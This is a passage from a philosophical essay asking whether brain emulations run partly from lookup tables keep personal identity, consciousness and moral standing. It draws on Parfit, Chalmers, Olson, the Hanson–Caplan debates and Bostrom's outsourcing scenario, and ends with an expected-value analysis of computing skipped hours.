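They could still object that the table has no psychology to preserve. A history-indexed table passes on only a record of past sensory input. It contains no intention to phone Ben, so no intention can cause the call. A state-carrying table avoids this objection if its memory number represents what the em believes and intends, which depends on how much the engineers chose to record.

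Parfit thinks we needn't choose between the three readings. Suppose a blind person gets artificial eyes that produce the same visual experiences as natural ones. Even if seeing requires the normal cause, so that this person doesn't really see, what they have is just as good. Similarly, Parfit thinks that even if psychological continuity with an unusual cause doesn't count as survival, it is about as good.

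### Remembering a skipped evening

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler objected to any attempt to explain identity through memory. We can only remember our own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes that the person who has it is the person who had the experience. Parfit replies with a wider notion, *quasi-memory*, that doesn't assume this. You have an accurate quasi-memory if:

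1. you seem to remember having an experience;
2. someone did have this experience;
3. your apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way.

In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking both a bell tower in Venice and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul confirms that he saw this and has kept the newspaper report. Jane should conclude that she is quasi-remembering how the lightning looked to Paul.

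Now suppose Ada remembers laughing with Ben on an evening that the computer looked up. The second condition depends on how the engineers filled the table. If an identical copy of Ada had already lived through the same evening in full, and emulations are conscious, then someone did laugh. The stored result passes the effects on to Ada, so she has an accurate quasi-memory of the copy's evening. The one reader who commented on *HashLife and Permutation City* made a similar prediction, that computing the tables would involve much of what the reader thinks of as consciousness.

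If a model predicted the evening without producing any experience, nobody laughed and Ada's memory is a delusion, even if she remembers exactly what would have happened. If the evening instead came from an approximate match in a lookup table, someone may have laughed, but at a slightly different story.

Jane can sometimes tell that a memory isn't hers, because in it she is shaving a beard and sees Paul's face in the mirror. Ada can't tell her copy's memories from her own this way, because her copy also saw Ada's face in the mirror.

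Parfit wouldn't worry about a few borrowed memories. He compares the connections in a life to the overlapping strands of a rope, and Jane doesn't become Paul by gaining a few of his memories. A HashEm, though, might get most of its memories from evenings that other copies lived through. In an exact table, those copies came from the same scanned woman and were in the same state as Ada when the evening began. Their memories are hardly a stranger's, but it becomes difficult to say which of the copies' lives is Ada's own.

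### Two ems, one entry

Ordinary copying turns one person into two candidates for being that person. Caching can also merge two candidates into one stored record. HashLife stores each arrangement of cells once, however many places it occurs in. If the computer treats each em as a block, two ems in the same state share one record, and the city's map points to it twice.

Suppose one copy of Ada works in the north office and another in the south. On Wednesday North Ada hears a joke that South Ada doesn't. By Thursday the joke has been trimmed from North Ada's memory, and the two are in the same state again. On Friday they get different phone calls and diverge again.

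It seems natural to count two people on Thursday, because each pointer reached the same point in the shared record through its own past and will move on according to what happens in its own office. But the engineers could save more computing by advancing the shared record once and using the result for both offices. No mental event would then belong to only one Ada, and it would be much less clear what made them two people.

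Philosophers have mostly discussed the reverse case, in which one person divides. According to Parfit, David Lewis's solution is that two people existed all along and shared their early stages. Olson compares them to railway lines that share track for part of their length. For Lewis, a person is the largest possible collection of stages that are all psychologically connected with one another.

If the engineers advance only one record on Thursday, everything that either Friday Ada inherits from Wednesday comes through that shared record. She is therefore as connected to Wednesday's South Ada as to Wednesday's North Ada. Under this rule, either Wednesday Ada can be combined with either Friday Ada, which gives the strange result that there are four people in two offices.

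Parfit would say that we have already described everything that happens, and that "one person or two?" is an *empty question*. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether this is the same club, there is no further fact to discover. We can call it the same club or a new one, but we would only be choosing a description.

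More controversially, Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival. If you are about to divide, you should care whether someone will be psychologically continuous with you, and it is no worse if two people will be. On Wednesday, North Ada can expect that two people on Friday will have her character, her plans and nearly all her memories. She loses a joke, but on his view she hasn't lost what matters in survival.

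This also removes an awkward consequence of the rule against branching. Olson points out that if continuity preserves you only when it doesn't branch, Martians could end your life by secretly scanning your brain and running a copy, and nobody would notice, including you. Under this rule, ems would face the same danger constantly, because any employer who started a second Ada would end the first. If identity isn't what matters, the employer has done Ada little harm, even though starting the copy may have ended her identity.

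Olson also doubts that copies preserve what matters. Suppose kidnappers are going to scan his brain without damaging it, start an upload and then torture either him or the upload, whichever he chooses. Olson says that even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the upload, so he can't regard its future as his own. Most people would probably choose as he does. But the upload would wake up remembering making the choice, and might well think it had chosen badly. Olson says he isn't very confident about what such reactions show.

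*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people's usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is something beyond psychological and physical facts, which Parfit denies. Parfit's view may therefore reassure an em about being copied but weaken the original person's reason for wanting to become an em.

### A person as a pattern

If a person is a pattern, as Moravec holds, then the two Adas on Thursday are one person in two places, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are one book. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if the mind is, like a book, an abstract object that can have many instances. Olson agrees that treating people as patterns would solve the puzzles about copying, but he thinks the view is impossible to take seriously, because people change and think, and patterns can do neither. If you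 move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square hasn't become round.

Hall's table is a good test of this objection because its rows never change, while Ada's memory number changes at nearly every lookup. Ada would never learn anything if she were the rows, and she would last a tenth of a second if she were the number.

Moravec could answer that Ada is the whole sequence of numbers the machine goes through. This is probably the best version of the view, but he would have to give up the quick answer, because North Ada and South Ada would then be two sequences that partly overlap.

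A good scan preserves both the pattern of activity among Ada's neurons and the pattern of her behaviour, but a trimmed table preserves only the pattern of her behaviour. Moravec, who accepted even drastic rewriting, would presumably say that this was enough for her to remain the same person.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people would feel safer if engineers replaced the brain a little at a time. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument on each side. The argument against scanning and copying starts with a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. The original, BioDave, wakes up in the clinic, and the copy, DigiDave, wakes up in the computer.

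1. DigiDave isn't Dave. BioDave is, which is why he keeps Dave's friends and possessions.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

One could reject the second step by saying that Dave survives as whoever most closely continues him, and that this is DigiDave if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to a different body. Chalmers thinks a better reply is that Dave divides and survives as both, although this raises the question of which of them would own Dave's property.

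The argument on the other side starts with engineers replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one replacement would kill him, so he should still be there after 100 months. The engineers could then make the same replacements over hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives a full replacement that takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant one, which amounts to scanning and copying.

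Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that identity depends on the intermediate stages. A ship can survive having every plank replaced over the years, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would also survive a destructive scan, but would hesitate before having one himself. When a 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine like Parfit's, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% the view that they would die.

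Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a scanned person would have to jump instantly from brain to computer without passing through the space between, which is unlike any ordinary movement. They are pessimistic about gradual uploading too, because they think it raises the same issues.

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) answer that gradual replacement involves many such jumps. The centre of each artificial neuron would be 10 to 100 microns from the centre of the neuron it replaced, and the neuron's function would move to the artificial one without crossing the space between them. Even at 10 microns each, the jumps for 100 billion neurons would add up to 1,000 kilometres. Gradual replacement also wouldn't be very slow, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second.

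Wiley and Koene see no reason why any particular distance or speed should make the difference between survival and death, especially if the finished brain is identical atom for atom. They conclude that gradual replacement and copying should be judged the same way, and they favour the view that people survive both.

Wiley and Koene's argument works well against worries about distance. It is weaker where it relies on the finished brains being the same, because a thing's history can matter to what it is. As Olson says, a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone made today wouldn't be the Rosetta Stone. He also says speed might matter, because material things can replace all their matter gradually but not all at once. Wiley and Koene would reply that minds aren't material things and have no location, so the disagreement depends on what kind of thing a person is.

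HashEms acquire their tables gradually, which on Chalmers's view might help them survive. He thinks a person could plausibly survive even a change to a wholly different cognitive architecture, as long as it happened one component at a time with enough psychological continuity at each stage. But if Wiley and Koene are right that speed doesn't affect survival, Ada is no safer with a table that grows over ten years than with one installed overnight. Their argument can't show that she survives in either case, because they compare different routes to the same finished brain, and a table is not the same thing as an emulation.

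An upload might also fail to be the same person because the scan missed something. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, criticises plans to upload people from a *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons. Such a map leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and other chemicals that can change what a neuron does and make someone calm or excited without altering the connections. Without these chemicals, an energetic person might end up as "a sickly sloth". Researchers mapped the connections between a worm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986 and still understand little about what those connections do.

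Hall stipulates that the em acts like the original, which rules out the sloth and means his engineers would have to reproduce the effects of these chemicals. Mandelbaum also thinks that what it is like to be you has some bearing on being you, and copying someone's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the copy feels the same, or feels anything.

### Does there have to be an experience?

Chalmers writes that if his upload had no capacity for consciousness, "arguably I do not exist at all". An essay in Nautilus similarly argues that if chips can't support consciousness, using them to replace the parts of your brain responsible for it would end your life as a conscious being, even if the result acted just like you.

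Some accounts of identity don't require experience. If you are an animal, as Olson believes, you were once an embryo with no mind, so you can exist without being conscious. But on this account the em still isn't the person who was uploaded, because uploading doesn't move the animal into the computer. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* describes the common-sense view that a person stops existing when the capacity for thought is lost, even if the brain survives.

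Psychological accounts allow gaps in consciousness. Parfit's traveller is unconscious for about an hour on the way to Mars, as people are in dreamless sleep. A table with no experience is a harder case. On its first day, it can still quasi-remember what Ada did the day before. On its second day, it seems to remember the first, but this apparent memory fails Parfit's second condition because nobody experienced that day. The same is true of every later day, so after ten years its most recent accurate quasi-memory is ten years old.

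Parfit doesn't think this alone would end Ada's life, because he allows that someone can survive complete amnesia if their other psychological connections continue. So the table might be continuous with Ada through its beliefs, intentions and character, if these can exist without experience. Mandelbaum doubts that desires can, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Many philosophers also think that a being without desires can't have beliefs. If both views are right, there is no psychological chain from Ada to the table. Parfit also says that a person must be self-conscious, so even an unbroken chain might lead to something that isn't a person.

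Input-output functionalists can avoid the problem because they hold that the table has Ada's beliefs, desires and experiences. Everyone else has to decide whether something that feels nothing can be the same person as Ada. If it can, being the same person is no longer a good reason to look forward to the future.

A HashEm is easier to accept as a survivor, because it still computes whatever is new. Suppose it finds 99% of its steps in the table and only the computed steps bring experience. It then computes 8,640 of the 864,000 steps in a day, so it is conscious for at most about fourteen minutes, probably in scattered fragments. That may be enough for Ada to have survived, but she would want to know how much of each day she would be conscious before agreeing to the scan.

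## Would they be human, and what depends on it?

Fourteen minutes of consciousness a day might be enough for Ada to remain the same person, but Hall also asks whether she would still be human. "Human" can mean belonging to the biological species, having a human psychology, or having the moral standing we give people, whose interests count when others decide what to do. An intelligent alien might have that standing without being human in either of the other senses.

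Ems are not members of the human species, but an em made by copying every neuron in a person's brain should start with a human psychology, since it has that person's mental habits. Hanson expects ems to lose some inclinations over time, perhaps for art, sex or parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

Caplan expects employers to copy only the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of *The Age of Em* and discussed the result in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By Hanson's count, Caplan clearly judged 19 statements and rejected 12 of them. Half of those rejections depended on the assumption that ems would have no real personalities and never disagree with each other. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing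 like that.

Hall stipulates that a table-run em behaves as if it had a human psychology. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson points out that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A faithful table would therefore make the em ask for a break whenever the original would have needed one, although nothing in the machine gets tired. The table has a human psychology if that means behaving in human ways, but if it means having the processes that normally produce the behaviour, the table may have only a record of their results.

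How anyone should treat the ems depends mostly on their moral standing. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* assumes that digital people just like us would be conscious and have human rights. It also counts beings quite unlike us as digital people if we can properly consider them humanity's descendants. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that consciousness isn't all that matters, because a being's body shapes what it wants and how it can act on its choices. Hall's table for a whole mind still controls muscles, but a table for the whole city may leave no individual with anything to control. Even a table with a body has choices to carry out only if it wants something.

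### What Hanson and Caplan disagree about

Hanson and Caplan argued about simulated brains in 2009, during a dispute over cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them). Hanson wrote that scientists have taken people apart and are fairly sure that signals between brain cells are all there is in their heads. Caplan replied on Econlib that nobody can see pain through a microscope, and that if neurology showed anything about feelings, it would be that they need a biological brain. He said you could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but not with a program that simulated one.

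*The Age of Em* sets aside the question of whether ems would be conscious, but its evaluation of their world depends on the answer. According to the chapter *Choices*, most people judge distant futures mainly by how warm and moral the inhabitants would be. Hanson thinks ems would do well by this standard, and also if judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate several scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), and then published his answers there. Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, a 5 to one that reaches the Age of Em, and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans die out a year later. Caplan wrote that such an extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson answered that a drop of 0.1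 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a great deal. He also mocked the idea that only creatures made of atoms with "exactly eight protons" (oxygen) can matter.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson defended calling ems "people" in his book, saying that nobody could read one that kept replacing the word with "machines that act like humans" and a philosophical disclaimer. Caplan replied that the wording wasn't the problem. He said the book hardly describes the lives of biological humans, even though they become fabulously rich almost overnight in its scenario, and that this omission makes sense only if ems are conscious. Caplan seems to be right that Hanson's evaluation needs conscious ems, because a future without biological humans could hardly deserve a 4.9 if nobody in it felt anything.

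In an August 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argues that expressing feelings is poor evidence of having them. Thermostats and Choose Your Own Adventure books respond to what people do, but they aren't conscious. *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than a typical person does, and a mouse expresses far simpler ones. A monk who has taken a vow of silence expresses very little, but nobody doubts that he is conscious. One commenter objected that the reader of an adventure book makes the decisions, not the book. Another thought ems would be conscious because they would process information exactly as he himself does. This is a better reply, but it relies on how an em works, not how it behaves.

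Hanson's main argument, in a post on Overcoming Bias, also starts from how things work:

1. As far as physicists know, everything consists of simple parts interacting in simple ways.
2. Suppose feelings are something extra. Either this extra thing causes people to say that they have feelings, or it doesn't.
3. If it does, it affects matter so strongly that physicists should have noticed.
4. If it doesn't, people say they have feelings for some unrelated reason, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were right.
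5. So feelings aren't something extra.

This is a strong argument against Caplan, who defends dualism, the view that the mind is more than matter. It doesn't refute someone who thinks feelings are physical but need living cells, because it doesn't establish which arrangements of parts have feelings. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson adds that Caplan relies too much on his intuition that nothing could be both mind and matter. Concepts that helped our ancestors organise their experience may not tell us what is possible.

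### What remains once the neurons are gone

Much of Hanson's case depends on a resemblance that Hall's engineers remove.

| Argument | For a neuron-by-neuron em | For a table-run em |
|---|---|---|
| A brain is only signals between cells, and the em reproduces them (Hanson) | Applies | Fails, because most of the signals no longer occur |
| Moral worth can't depend on the kind of atom (Hanson) | Applies | Misses the objection, which is about organisation |
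| Our concepts can't show that conscious machines are impossible (Hanson) | Applies | Applies, but gives no reason to think that this machine is conscious |
| Things can express feelings without having them (Caplan) | Applies, though the em also works like a brain | Applies, with no such resemblance to set against it |
| A simulated brain can't put out a fire (Caplan) | Applies | Applies equally |

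Hanson's argument about coincidence even counts against the table having feelings. He sees no need to believe in extra feelings if something else explains why people report them. The table outputs reports of feelings because engineers stored them there, so we don't need present feelings to explain the reports.

Hanson could reply that feelings aren't extra to a table either. He describes a feeling as an internal state that tracks how well things are going for a creature and influences what it does. A memory number with a full record might contain such a state, whereas a trimmed one might have no separate part that does this. He also considers a system that has some of a human's inner states, but with those states unconnected to the world. He thinks that whether it has feelings is mostly a question of which concept of feeling would be most useful. Hall's table is nearly the reverse case, with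 the right connections to the world but few of the inner states, and Hanson might say the same about it. But if people use the concept to decide whom to help, they still have to choose whether it covers the table.

HashEms also lie outside Hanson's scenario. He assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise ems in useful ways beyond a limited set of tweaks. This assumption may rule out replacing large brain regions with algorithms, but it doesn't rule out caching, which works even if nobody understands the stored results.

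### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how, even without lookup tables, competition could leave a society with no people in it. Uploads can copy themselves, so the kinds that earn more than they cost will multiply. An upload might save money by hiring a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that do this would gradually displace those that insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be an enormously productive society of interacting programs, none of which has any welfare. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes this scenario and lists our inability to become "mindless outsourcers" among the present limits on how far people can change.

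The scenario assumes that minds divide into standard parts that work with other people's parts. Bostrom concedes that a language program may have to fit a particular decision-making program so closely that the most efficient arrangement is a bundle much like a human mind, but he sees no reason to be confident that this is so. The scenario also assumes that the specialised programs aren't conscious, which seems safer for an arithmetic program than for one that can articulate anything you think.

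The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a similar development in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). A car-battery company replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines. Then its human shareholders and customers disappear too, until companies run by algorithms trade only with each other. Alexander thinks the Age of Em would be an early stage of this process, because employers could give ems the equivalent of stimulants or control their reward centres until they thought only about work.

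Hanson replied that this underrates how useful human minds are. Wandering thoughts help people notice hidden problems, and friendship and love help them form working relationships. Competition should therefore lead employers to repair and reuse these abilities. One commenter objected that an em needing 10% less processing power for the same work could take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to keep trimming ems.

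Hanson's reply works better against Alexander's drugged workers than against HashEms. If a daydream leads Ada to notice a mistake in a contract, an employer who removes her ability to daydream loses the discovery, but a lookup table can store the discovery without reproducing the daydream. The more useful a human ability is, the more carefully the table has to preserve its effects, but it doesn't have to preserve the experience that went with them. Leisure is especially vulnerable because customers don't pay for it directly.

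Bostrom's scenario also depends on unregulated competition. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of mind prosper. For ems, this might mean taxing skipped hours or subsidising full computation. A city that acted alone would have higher costs than its rivals.

### Why asking them doesn't help

Hanson asks readers to consider the em world from its inhabitants' point of view before rejecting it, and predicts that most ems will think it good to be an em. This advice doesn't help if the ems run from tables, because the engineers chose the entries to match what the original ems would have said. The favourable answers would be the same whether or not anyone felt anything.

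Evidence should change your opinion only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that Ada's table is conscious, and it then says, "Of course I'm conscious." The table was certain to say this whether or not it was conscious, so the chance is still 30%. The same is true of its answer to any other question. If the original Ada would have panicked about the conversion, the table's answers will sound panicked too, and they are no better as evidence than calm answers would have been. An answer the original wouldn't have given would show that an entry was faulty, not that experience had been lost. Preserved answers cause the same problem for scientific theories of consciousness.

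Testimony from a neuron-by-neuron em is better evidence, because nobody wrote its answers in advance and they come from processes like those behind our own reports. But it is evidence only about that em. Like you, the em can only offer an opinion about whether a table would be conscious. A HashEm that has just skipped an evening can't help either, because it can't tell that it skipped anything.

### Choosing without knowing

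An owner who can't find out whether the tables are conscious still has to decide whether to use them. Let *V* be the value of the experience in the hours the tables would skip, and *C* the extra cost of computing those hours in full.

| What is true | Loss from using tables | Loss from computing in full |
|---|---|---|
| Ems are never conscious | None | *C* |
| Ems are conscious, and so are their tables | None | *C* |
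| Ems are conscious, but their tables aren't | *V* | *C* |

If *q* is the chance that neuron-by-neuron ems are conscious, and *r* is the chance that their tables are conscious if the ems are, the expected loss from using tables is *q*(1 − *r*)*V*. With *q* at 50% and *r* at 20%, the expected loss is 0.4*V*, so full computation is worthwhile if *V* is more than 2.5 times *C*.

The size of the population makes this harder. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* discusses the worry that the interests of possibly conscious beings could, in total, outweigh those of humans. Trillions of ems could make *V* enormous even if they are unlikely to be conscious. But besides money, *C* includes the help the same resources could give biological humans, who certainly are conscious.

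Caching could also free resources to run more ems. With 99% of cases in the table, a city needs about 91 times fewer resources, so those used for one fully computed city could run 91 cached ones. If only computed steps produce experience, the cached cities together would contain 91% as much as the full one, because each still computes 1% of its steps. If lookups produce experience too, the cached cities would contain 91 times as much. Someone who wanted as much experience as possible should therefore choose caching if the chance that lookups produce experience is above about 0.1%.

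That result assumes that scattered tenths of a second are worth as much as unbroken hours, and that owners spend the savings on more ems. If they keep the money, 99% of the experience may be lost. Ada might also reasonably object that new ems in another city don't make up for her own missing evenings.

*V* could also be negative. Caplan writes on Econlib that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". If so, a table without experience would spare them this suffering, and computing every hour would be the more dangerous choice. The owner could ask the ems about their lives before converting them. If neuron-by-neuron ems are conscious, their answers are evidence of whether those lives are good or bad.

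The owner could reduce the risk by storing each em's starting state, any random numbers used and all its outside input. Someone could then compute the skipped hours if they turned out to matter. If an em received a million bits every tenth of a second, a century of its input would take up about 4,000 terabytes, a thousandth of the space needed to store every billion-bit memory number. The later run might produce the experience of Ada's evening, though she might not accept it as hers.
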